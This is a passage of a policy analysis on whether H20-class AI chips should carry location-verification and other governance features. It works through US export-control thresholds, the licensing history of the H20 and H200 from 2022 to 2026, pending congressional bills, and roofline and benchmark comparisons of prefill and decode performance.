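# Whether inference-oriented AI chips such as the Nvidia H20 should carry governance features

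## The H20, the rules it was designed to meet, and the question it raises

The H20 is a data-centre AI chip that Nvidia, the leading American maker of such chips, designed for the Chinese market. At the time, US export law restricted AI chips according to how fast they calculate, so Nvidia cut the H20's computing speed to just under the limit and kept its memory and its links to other chips at full strength. As a result, the H20 calculates slowly for its generation but moves data quickly. In April 2025 the US government restricted it anyway, because of its bandwidth, but three months later signalled that sales might resume.

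Congress has meanwhile moved towards a different kind of control. A bill that was close to passage in December 2026 would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have some means of showing where they are. Any such mandate must define which chips it covers, and the H20 looks too weak to include if the test is computing speed. The argument for including it anyway is that running AI models now matters about as much to developers as training them, and that fast memory is more valuable than fast arithmetic for much of this work.

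### Terms

Developers train a model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, and it has two stages. Prefill processes the whole prompt at once and is limited mainly by computing speed. Decode then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and is limited mainly by memory bandwidth.

Training and inference overlap more than those definitions suggest. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer's software scores the attempts and adjusts the model accordingly. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is inference even though it happens during a training run.

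Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processors, usually measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips, which matters because large models do not fit on one chip.

US export law has its own measure of computing speed, total processing performance or TPP:

TPP = dense trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

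The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip processes. A chip that handles 16-bit numbers can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels out that advantage. "Dense" means the operation count excludes any speedup from skipping zeros. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Both measures appear in ECCN 3A090, the entry on the US export-control list that covers advanced AI chips.

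A governance feature is a function in a chip's hardware, firmware or software that lets someone other than the chip's operator verify or limit where or how it is used. The feature lawmakers discuss most is location verification. Usually, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the time the reply takes determines the maximum possible distance between the chip and the server.

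An H20-class chip is any data-centre accelerator with a TPP below the 3A090 thresholds but memory bandwidth near or above that of an unrestricted flagship of its generation. The H20 is the best-known example, but the argument is about the whole class because chipmakers can release more chips like it.

### The specification and the threshold sum

Official figures for the H20 are hard to find. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a would-be buyer posting as 12150073 could find no official datasheet and was advised to contact the sales team. The figures in circulation come from the trade press, such as TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Such tables need some care. Guru3D lists the memory bandwidth of the H100, the unrestricted flagship of the same generation, as 3.6 TB/s, while Nvidia's datasheet lists 3.35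 TB/s. But TweakTown and Guru3D agree on the H20's memory, memory bandwidth and interconnect.

The table compares the H20 with the H100 and the later H200, whose datasheet is available through the reseller ServerDirect. All three belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, since followed by Blackwell and then Rubin. Nvidia's advertised speeds for the H100 and H200 assume "sparsity", which doubles the nominal rate by skipping zeros that sit in a fixed pattern. The table lists half those speeds because TPP requires dense figures.

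| | H20 | H100 (SXM) | H200 (SXM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Dense 16-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | 148 | about 990 | about 990 |
| Dense 8-bit speed (trillions of operations per second) | 296 | about 1,979 | about 1,979 |
| TPP | 2,368 | about 15,830 | about 15,830 |

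So the H20 has about 15% of the H100's computing speed and 119% of its memory bandwidth, with more memory and the same interconnect.

Its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368, and the 16-bit figure gives the same answer (148 × 16). Since the revision of October 2023, a chip has fallen under 3A090 if it meets any one of these tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more;
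- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H20 falls well outside the first test and avoids the third by 32 points of TPP, or 1.3%. The other two tests depend on die area. The only figure to hand for the full-size Hopper die, 814 square millimetres, comes from a draft table on Wikipedia, which is a weak source. If the H20 uses that die, its density is 2,368 / 814, or about 2.9, below the lower limit of 3.2. The exact area doesn't change this result as long as the die is larger than 740 square millimetres.

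Perversely, a smaller and cheaper chip with exactly the H20's speed and bandwidth would fail that last test and need a licence, because its density would be higher. The H20 passes partly because its computing power is modest for such a large chip. None of the four tests covers memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could have doubled it without changing the chip's status under 3A090.

The H20 fits the limit too closely for this to be a coincidence. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) called the chip part of a line that Nvidia "explicitly designed to comply with previous US curbs". The close fit also suggests that the trade-press figure of 296 is not a sparse number. If it were, the true TPP would be half as high, and Nvidia would have left half of the permitted speed unused.

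### How the rules and the chips shaped each other, 2022 to 2025

The H20 came from Nvidia's second round of redesign. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, introduced 3A090. It restricted chips that had both a computing speed of at least 4,800, on a measure much like today's TPP, and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 GB/s. A chip below either threshold was exempt, so Nvidia reduced the bandwidth. Its A800 kept the computing speed of the restricted A100 but cut the interconnect to 400 GB/s, which Guru3D compares with 900 GB/s for the H20.

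BIS closed that route in October 2023 by dropping the interconnect condition, so that arithmetic speed alone could bring a chip under control. It also added a performance density threshold to stop buyers from getting round the speed limit with a larger number of small chips. Nvidia now had to reduce arithmetic speed but no longer had any reason to limit interconnect. The H20 was therefore slower at arithmetic than the chip it replaced, but its interconnect went back to the full 900 GB/s. Whether this change benefited the United States depends on which resource AI developers are short of, and that may have changed since 2023.

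The US government informed Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement came as a notice to the company; BIS did not rewrite 3A090. According to Nvidia's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that achieves the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, by Nellis and Freifeld for Reuters, reported that the Commerce Department had also restricted AMD's MI308 and other equivalents.

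This was the first time that US controls on AI chips had used memory bandwidth as a reason to restrict a processor, and advocates of covering H20-class chips can fairly cite it. But the precedent is weaker than it looks, because the concern Nellis and Freifeld reported was that the chip's fast connections would suit it to a supercomputer, which involves linking many chips together, not inference. The notice also gave no number for "a combination" of two bandwidths. A mandate for a whole industry would have to be more precise than a notice to a single company, which can ask what the terms mean.

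Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter to 27 April 2025, about a tenth of its revenue, and took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments that no longer had a market.

The first version of the restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a truce in its trade war with China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The revenue share raises money without blocking sales or adding a governance feature to the chips, so the government learns nothing new about where the chips go or what they do.

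### The H200 overtakes the H20

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS implemented this in a rule published in the Federal Register on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, BIS reviews licence applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar processors case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 exports. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use. Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening. A third party had to test the chips in the United States for performance and security, so the chips had to be imported first, which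 made them subject to a 25% tariff.

The testing condition is the closest the H200 policy came to verification, but it ends when the chip ships. An inspector can confirm that a chip is the model on the licence, but the inspection provides no information about the chip after it is installed abroad, which is when a governance feature would operate.

On paper the H200 also makes the H20 redundant. It has more memory, 20% more memory bandwidth, the same interconnect and nearly seven times the computing speed. A Chinese developer able to buy H200s freely would want H20s only if they were much cheaper. The importance of H20-class chips therefore depends partly on US policy, and is greater when the US withholds the H200 from China.

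In practice, few H200s reached China at first. Nvidia (2026) reported for the quarter to July 2026 that it held licences for small amounts, that the Chinese government was restricting purchases, and that it had shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed. These shipments made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, and Nvidia could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

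In the next quarter, the three months to 25 October 2026, sales to China reached $2.4 billion, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue. On 17 November the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced without giving a reason that the shipments had stopped.

It is not entirely clear which chips made up the $2.4 billion. Press accounts have described them only as less advanced chips. Kress called them "licensed Hopper" products, according to CBS News, and the Hopper family includes both the H200 and the H20. Nvidia did not disclose how much of the sum came from the H200, according to Financial Express. Most of it probably did, since the H200 was the subject of the 2026 licensing programme and is the only China-bound chip that Nvidia's report for the previous quarter discusses in connection with that programme. The H20's share could be anything from nothing to a substantial minority, so the $2.4 billion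 does not prove continuing Chinese demand for H20s.

Citing Reuters, Financial Express also reports that around 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. The $2.4 billion figure cannot describe the same shipments, because it would work out to $4,000 per chip, far too little for a flagship data-centre chip. The coverage does not explain how so many chips came to be in Hong Kong.

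### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Companies can use chips without owning them by renting time on them in somebody else's data centre, and Chinese companies had been doing this in South-East Asia. The export rules of October 2023 barred shipments to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rules did not expressly state whether a chip in Malaysia was "for" a company in Beijing that only rented it. BIS now maintains that such renting was always a violation, which has surprised some people in the industry.

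The new rule settles the matter for the future, whether or not that reading is correct. The rule, which BIS (2026) announced on 15 November, aims to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". It took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers with American parent companies.

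Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that covered items are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to a company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Linked data centres that share workloads count together towards this threshold, and access through an intermediary also counts. A data centre that already has the chips must get permission if it later starts to serve such a customer at that scale.

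Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. But the control covers only items in 3A090 (except paragraph c, on high-bandwidth memory sold separately) and 4A090, the matching entry for computers that contain such chips. The H20 is just outside 3A090. On the arithmetic above, a foreign data centre containing only H20s would seem to fall outside the new control, whatever its size, unless BIS issued its own notice, as the rule permits.

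Adding the H20 to the list would only partly fix this, because the limit is measured in TPP. It takes about 5,070 H20s to reach 12,000,000 TPP, and together they would have about 20,000 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while 760 H100s have about 2,500. A customer who cared mainly about decode could therefore rent roughly eight times as much memory bandwidth in H20s as in H100s before reaching the limit. BIS thus recreated the H20 problem on a smaller scale, three years after the rule that gave rise to the chip.

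### Three bills in one defence package

Congress has been considering three measures on chips and China together. Beijing protested a July 2026 move to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, South China Morning Post). The defence bill is attractive because it has passed every year for half a century.

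- The AI OVERWATCH Act is about refusing sales. It would block chips of the calibre of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one generation beyond the H200, from going to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The version first introduced in the House also gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences, during which it could block them by joint resolution. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced that version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, as Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, reported.
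- The Chip Security Act is about features. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act is about the machines that make chips. It would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and it would not touch Nvidia's own sales directly, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, notes.

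On 23 November, a proposed Senate amendment included a ban on exporting some of the most powerful chips, while the defence bill that the House had passed had nothing comparable. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final package, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg. She wrote that his was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders and that their texts had undergone minimal changes.

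That is not yet law. At the time of Eastland's report, negotiators had not released the package, which her sources expected within days, and the votes on it were still to come. The White House usually makes its last requests for changes at this stage. In 2025, a chip measure was dropped similarly late in the process, when Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got the GAIN AI Act removed from the same annual bill. The act would have let American companies buy AI chips before any went to China. The political climate in 2026 is much less friendly to Nvidia. In the same week as Scott's decision, the company announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to adopt its own software for tracking where processors are. An industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

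Only the Chip Security Act would put governance features on chips, and which chips it covers depends on how "advanced" is defined. According to Eastland, Senator Elizabeth Warren, who backs all three bills, summed up the act's aim by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Taken literally, that includes the H20, but a definition based on TPP might well exclude it.

### The case for coverage, premise by premise

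Two policies for the H20 are easy to confuse. One is to refuse to sell it to Chinese companies, which the April 2025 licence requirement came close to doing. The other is to sell it, to China or anyone else, on condition that it carries location verification or some other governance feature. The first is meant to deny buyers computing power, while the second lets them have it and is meant to reveal or control something about how they use it. Evidence that the H20 is a good chip is relevant to both policies but is not enough to choose between them.

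The case for putting H20-class chips under a mandate for features needs four things to be true:

1. Inference compute matters at the frontier. A developer that can run more inference, including the rollouts inside reinforcement learning, must be able to build materially more capable systems or run the most capable ones much more widely. If the extra inference only makes an ordinary chatbot cheaper to serve, there is little reason to keep track of the chips that supply it.

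2. H20-class chips supply that compute well. High memory bandwidth on a datasheet is a promising sign and no more than that. What counts is how much useful output the chips deliver across prefill, decode and training, in numbers that a developer could really obtain, and against whatever else that developer could buy or rent.

3. The features would achieve something on these chips. Location verification has an obvious use when a smuggler moves a restricted chip from Singapore to Shenzhen. The H20 was made to be sold in China. If a licensed H20 in a Chinese data centre answers a location check, the check confirms that the chip is where everyone expected it to be. So the case has to name the misuse that a feature would reveal or prevent.

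4. A rule can pick these chips out at an acceptable cost. TPP cannot do it, since the H20 exists because of where the TPP line runs. A rule that used bandwidth could do it, but might also catch chips that nobody means to regulate, and every feature brings expense, possible security holes and a reason for buyers to look elsewhere.

Most of the public argument about the H20 rests on the first two premises, which support an outright ban just as well as a mandate for governance features. Someone who accepts both but doubts the third has a case for withholding the chips or leaving them alone, but not for adding the features.

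## What makes a chip suited to inference

The H20 calculates far more slowly than the H100 but moves data slightly faster. The slower calculation matters more in prefill, because prefill involves a great deal of arithmetic for each byte of data moved. Decode involves very little, so the faster data movement matters more there.

### Why prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip

A model's weights, the numbers its developers set during training, can take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes. The fast storage beside a chip's processors is far smaller. The H100 version tested in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) has a 60 MB shared cache. So the weights stay in the chip's main memory, and the chip sends them to the processors every time the model runs. For each token, the processors do roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition.

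In prefill the whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to every token. A 2,000-token prompt requires 4,000 operations per weight fetched. Memory can easily supply weights fast enough, so computing speed determines how long prefill takes.

During decode, the model generates tokens one at a time because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. To write a single answer, the chip fetches all the weights from memory for every token and does two operations with each weight. The processors are idle most of the time, and memory bandwidth limits how fast the chip can generate tokens.

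Operators reduce the waste by batching, or decoding answers for many users at the same time. With 50 answers at once, the processors perform 100 operations per weight instead of two. With a large enough batch, decode is also limited by computing speed, so any comparison of decode speeds needs to include the batch size.

Two ratios make this exact, and *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the standard definitions:

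- Arithmetic intensity, I = operations ÷ bytes moved, is a property of the job.
- Machine balance, R = peak computing speed ÷ memory bandwidth, is a property of the chip.

The roofline rule then gives the highest speed the chip can reach on the job:

attainable speed = the lesser of peak computing speed and (memory bandwidth × I)

Memory bandwidth limits a job's speed when the job's intensity, I (operations per byte moved to or from memory), is below R, the chip's peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth. Above R, the limit is arithmetic. For 8-bit arithmetic, R is 296 / 4.0 = 74 operations per byte on the H20 and 1,979 / 3.35 = 591 on the H100. A job with an intensity of 300 would therefore keep an H20's processors fully busy and leave an H100's idle about half the time.

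### A worked example

A dense model uses every one of its weights for every token. If it has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, they take up 70 GB. This example covers only the weights for now.

Each decode step has to move 70 GB. That takes at least 17.5 milliseconds (ms) on an H20, at 4,000 GB/s, and 20.9 ms on an H100, at 3,350 GB/s, whether the batch contains one sequence or thirty. The arithmetic grows with the batch because each sequence needs 140 billion operations per step, which take 0.47 ms on the H20 and 0.07 ms on the H100.

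The H20 becomes compute-limited when arithmetic takes as long as memory traffic. Memory traffic takes 17.5 ms per step and arithmetic takes 0.47 ms per sequence, so this happens at about 37 sequences. The H100 becomes compute-limited at about 295. Between those two points, the H20's steps grow longer as sequences are added while the H100's stay at 20.9 ms, and the H100 becomes faster than the H20 at about 44 sequences.

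| Sequences in the batch | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 16 | 914 | 766 |
| 37 | 2,114 | 1,771 |
| 44 | 2,114 | 2,106 |
| 128 | 2,114 | 6,126 |
| 295 | 2,114 | about 14,100 |

So the H20 is 19% faster at small batches, and the H100 is about 6.7 times faster at full load.

Prefill is at the H100's end of this range even with a single user. A 2,000-token prompt takes 0.95 seconds on the H20 and 0.14 seconds on the H100, so even a lone user may be better off with the H100. Compared with the H100, the H20 takes 0.40 ms longer to process each prompt token and 3.4 ms less to generate each output token. It therefore delivers the complete answer sooner only if the answer is at least about an eighth as long as the prompt. A chatbot asked for an essay easily meets that condition, but a program that reads 27,000 tokens of code and writes 1,000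 does not, unless it can reuse most of the prompt processing from an earlier request.

The roofline is an upper bound, and real software can fall well short of it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights decoding one sequence at a time. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. The paper did not test the H20, but its results suggest that the H20's 19% lead in bandwidth over the H100 may not produce a 19% lead in output.

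The matrix instruction on Hopper chips handles one side of a calculation in fixed blocks of 64 rows, which matters more for the H20 than for the H100. If the software lays the batch along that side, a batch of 16 requires as much arithmetic as a batch of 64. In the worked example, this would raise the arithmetic time per step to 30 ms on the H20, longer than the memory traffic takes, but to only 4.5 ms on the H100, still shorter than the memory traffic takes. Engineers can avoid this by swapping the two sides of the calculation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Together with SGLang*, did so on H20s at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, and gained about 8% at the smallest batches.

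### Long contexts

During decoding, a model also keeps a key-value cache, a record of every earlier token in the conversation, and reads it at each step. Batching lets many sequences share each read of the weights, but every sequence has its own cache. In long conversations, reading the cache can take up most of the time in each step.

*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI developer StepFun, gives cache sizes for Qwen3 32B, a dense model from Alibaba. Each step reads about 1.07 GB per sequence at a context of 8,000 tokens and 4.29 GB at 32,000. Suppose the 70-billion-weight model has a cache of the same size, and the operator has spread its weights over so many chips that reading them takes negligible time. When the times for arithmetic and cache reads are added together for each sequence, the H100's lead falls from 6.7 times to about 1.9 times at 8,000 tokens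 and 1.1 times at 32,000. At 128,000 tokens, the H20 is about 9% faster.

The cache also takes up memory, which favours the H20 because it has more. After loading the 70 GB of weights, a single H20 has 26 GB left and a single H100 has 10 GB. At 8,000 tokens per conversation, the H20 can hold 24 conversations and the H100 can hold 9, which works out to about 1,000 tokens per second against 380. An H100 operator would spread the model over several chips to avoid this limit, but the difference matters to someone who has only a few chips.

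All this assumes a conventional cache. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models feature in most of the H20 benchmarks, uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache and does much more arithmetic on each byte of it. StepFun puts the figure at 512 operations per byte for DeepSeek-V3 and 32 for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The H20 can do 74 operations for each byte it reads from memory, so it is limited by bandwidth on the Qwen model and by arithmetic on DeepSeek's. With DeepSeek's design, the H20's disadvantage grows with context length.

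StepFun estimated decoding costs using rental prices of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800 (Nvidia's earlier China-market chip, with the H100's computing speed and memory bandwidth but a slower interconnect). With an 8,000-token context, it put the cost of decoding a million tokens of DeepSeek-V3 at about $0.16 on H20s and $0.07 on H800s. For Qwen3 235B, the H20 is cheaper, at about $0.08 compared with $0.14 on H800s. These are theoretical costs that assume perfect utilisation, but the differences are large enough that the H800 would remain cheaper for DeepSeek-V3 and the H20 for Qwen3 even if the estimates were considerably off.

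Developers can also redesign a model to suit the chip. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, converted a DeepSeek model so that it could decode with less arithmetic and more memory traffic. On eight H20-3e chips, a version of the H20 with 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, the conversion increased output by 22% to 35% at equal batch sizes. The converted model scored about the same on eight standard tests (an average of 77.79% against 77.84%), but it was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

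### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the largest open models are no longer dense. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. When the batch is large, the chips still have to read every expert, because some token in the batch will need it, but each expert works on only a small share of the tokens. The arithmetic per byte drops accordingly. If S is the share of experts that a token uses, StepFun's formula for the batch at which the chip becomes compute-limited is:

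batch for a mixture-of-experts model = batch for a dense model ÷ S

DeepSeek-V3 uses eight of its 256 experts for each token, plus one that all tokens share, so S is about 9/256. The H20's threshold rises from 37 sequences to about 1,050, and the H100's from 295 to about 8,400, counted across all the chips that share the experts. The crossover rises from 44 to about 1,260. This favors the H20, because a batch of 1,000 is much easier to fill than one of 8,000.

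In DeepSeek's models, the mixture-of-experts layers favour the H20, while the attention design favours the H100. Roofline analysis alone doesn't show which effect is larger in practice.

### Splitting prefill from decode

Large operators now often run prefill and decode on separate machines and send the cache from one to the other, so each stage can use the chip that suits it. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, studied this arrangement using H20s and H200s. The model had a trillion parameters, and requests averaged about 27,000 tokens of new input and 1,024 of output.

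The researchers measured how fast each stage ran and used the results to model the whole system. For a cluster of 96 H20s running this workload, the best split was 72 chips for prefill and 24 for decode. Although the H20 is called an inference chip, three-quarters of the cluster would be doing prefill, the stage of inference it is bad at.

Replacing 32 of 96 H20s with H200s, which took over the longer prompts, raised modelled throughput by 54% and cut the average wait for the first token from 4.4 seconds to 2.2. H200s cost more, and at equal cost the gain was about 15%, which is useful but modest. The cache traffic used about 13% of a 100-gigabit Ethernet link, so the two kinds of chip could be in different data centres. However, the AI model had an unusually small cache, and conventional designs would need much faster links.

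H20s are therefore worth somewhat more to a developer that also has some chips with high computing speed, even if those chips are elsewhere.

### What H20s deliver in practice

The two most detailed public benchmarks come from engineers at Ant Group working with SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Zhang and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20s with 96 GB of memory each. On prompts of 4,096 tokens, an eight-chip machine processed 16,500 input tokens per second when assigned to prefill and produced 5,700 output tokens per second when assigned to decode.

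The newer benchmark, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), uses a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The engineers ran prefill on the 96 GB H20 and decode on a 141 GB version, because decode must hold the cache of every active conversation. The table gives output per decode chip for inputs of about 4,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | Sequences per chip | Output tokens per second per chip |
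| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, 96 GB H20 (Zhang and colleagues) | 12 | 423 |
| | 32 | 675 |
| | 48 | 714 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 141 GB H20 (LMSYS) | 1 | 77 |
| | 8 | 397 |
| | 16 | 584 |
| | 32 | 760 |

In both sets of figures, the gains in output shrink as sequences are added, as the roofline predicts. On V4-Pro, output rose fivefold from one sequence to eight but did not quite double from eight to 32. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains on R1 to computation and communication both nearing their limits.

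Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that arithmetic in particular can limit output at large batch sizes. Their system used speculative decoding, in which a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks the guesses in one pass. This uses spare arithmetic capacity to reduce memory traffic. At a batch size of one, guessing further ahead raised output from 43 tokens per second to 52. At a batch size of 32, it cut output from 675 to 554 because the chip had no arithmetic capacity to spare.

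The closest comparison with a full-speed Hopper chip comes from *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable*, which gives a figure for DeepSeek-V3, a model with the same architecture as R1. With a similar context and the same limit of 50 ms per token, V3 reached 2,324 tokens per second per chip on Hopper hardware without speculative decoding, about 3.4 times the H20's 675. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-chip H100 machine, 3.2 and 3.9 times the H20 figures. Its prompts were only half as long, so this comparison overstates the H100's advantage.

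At commercial load, an H20 decodes DeepSeek's models at between a quarter and a third of the speed of a full Hopper chip. That is much faster than the 15% expected from its computing speed, but much slower than expected from its bandwidth. At StepFun's rental prices, the full Hopper chip costs 2.5 times as much, so the H20 also produces somewhat fewer tokens per dollar.

The H20 does far better when serving one user at a time, even against newer hardware. LMSYS measured up to 271 tokens per second for V4-Pro on one machine with eight 141 GB H20s. The published figure for Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, is 383.7, only 1.42 times as high, even though the B300 has 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about 46 times the peak computing speed in the number formats each chip used. LMSYS did not run the B300 test, so the two figures may not be perfectly comparable, but the comparison is good evidence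 that computing speed hardly matters at a batch size of one.

The gap widens again when many users share the machine. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* reports about 11,200 tokens per second per chip on the GB300, another Blackwell product, with V4-Pro producing roughly 50 tokens per second for each user. The H20 reaches about 417 at that pace. It is unclear whether the GB300 figure includes input tokens. The GB300 is 27 times faster if they are excluded, but closer to 3 times faster if they are included, since the test used eight input tokens for every output token.

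### Is the H20 20% faster than the H100?

The comparison between the H20's and H100's inference speeds has been influential in the policy debate and dates back to at least November 2023. That month, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. Nvidia had only product samples at the time. *Ban the H20* (Somala) reported 20% more "peak tokens per second" and 25% less delay between tokens at low batch sizes. When the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, later called for a halt to H20 shipments, it described the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 for inference, without these qualifications.

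The number is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, 4.0 / 3.35 = 1.19. It is a fair estimate for decode when:

- the batch is small, below about 40 sequences per chip for a dense model;
- the model uses a conventional cache, not DeepSeek's compressed one;
- prompts are short relative to answers, or a separate machine handles prefill;
- the software uses the same share of the available bandwidth on both chips.

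Somala's word "peak" is poorly chosen, because the H100 is several times faster at peak total output. The only direct test at hand is a Llama2-13B benchmark, reposted on BestHub, in which the H20 ran at 1.1 times the H100's speed with a batch size of 16. The source is weak, but the result is plausible, since that batch size is well within the range where the H20 should be faster, and its slower prefill would reduce its lead.

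The H20 is up to 20% faster than the H100 at decode in small batches. Operators try to keep their chips busy, so these conditions mostly describe a premium low-delay service or an owner with more chips than work. In a busy data centre, the evidence suggests that the H20 is three or four times slower. It could still matter, even with a quarter of an H100's useful output, if a developer can get a million of them.

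### Which chips count as inference-oriented

Machine balance is not enough on its own to define an inference-oriented chip. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* gives the example of an ordinary computer processor that does a trillion operations per second and has 50 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Its balance is 20, which would make it more inference-oriented than the H20, but it would need 1.4 seconds to produce each token of the 70-billion-weight model. A useful definition needs a minimum bandwidth as well as a limit on computing speed, which is why an H20-class chip must come near the bandwidth of an unrestricted flagship.

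The H200, at the top of the range, is hard to classify because it beats the H20 on both bandwidth and computing speed. IFP describes it as an H100 logic die with six stacks of newer memory instead of five. Its balance is 412, between the H20's 74 and the H100's 591. Anyone choosing a chip for inference would prefer it to the H20, but it isn't H20-class, because its TPP is far above the 3A090 thresholds and it also trains models well. The newer H20s with 4.8 TB/s have the H200's bandwidth but the old H20's computing speed, so they are clearly H20-class.

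A chip's advantage in memory bandwidth also shrinks as newer chips come out. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) divides bandwidth by model size to get the fastest possible decode speed for one user. For a model with 70 billion 4-bit weights, the limit is 96 tokens per second on an H100, 137 on an H200 and 229 on Nvidia's B200. The same calculation gives 114 for the H20, which is more than the H100, the flagship of its generation, but about half as much as the next-generation B200.

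Prefill chips have the opposite balance of computing speed and memory bandwidth to the H20. Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX for prefill on long prompts, and Huawei's Ascend 950PR has a similar purpose. Prefill needs little memory bandwidth, so these chips can combine high computing speed with cheaper, slower memory. Their makers accurately market them for inference, but their bandwidth is too low for the H20 class.

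Chips from the American designer Groq are an extreme example of design for decode. They hold the weights in memory on the chip itself, which is extremely fast but so small that a large model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. Computing speed matters little when the batch is small. *LIMINAL* (2025) estimates that decode then uses at most 1% of the available computing power, whether the weights are in ordinary or on-chip memory. In the H20-class definition, "memory bandwidth" should therefore mean the bandwidth of whichever memory holds the weights. Otherwise, the definition would miss some of the fastest decode chips.

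Gaming cards fall outside the class because they are not data-centre chips and lack a flagship's bandwidth. They have plenty of computing speed but much less memory, 24 GB on Nvidia's RTX 4090 for instance, and no fast direct link to other cards. They run small models well, but the 70 GB model would need at least three of them just for its weights.

The term "inference-oriented" is imprecise, because every chip here can be used for inference. A chip's balance between arithmetic and bandwidth suits it to one stage of inference more than the other, so "decode-oriented" would be a more accurate name for the H20. Even that name would describe only what the chip does best, and an operator may use it for something else. Moonshot's design, for example, periodically switches H20 machines between prefill and decode as traffic changes.

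## How far inference compute decides what frontier AI can do

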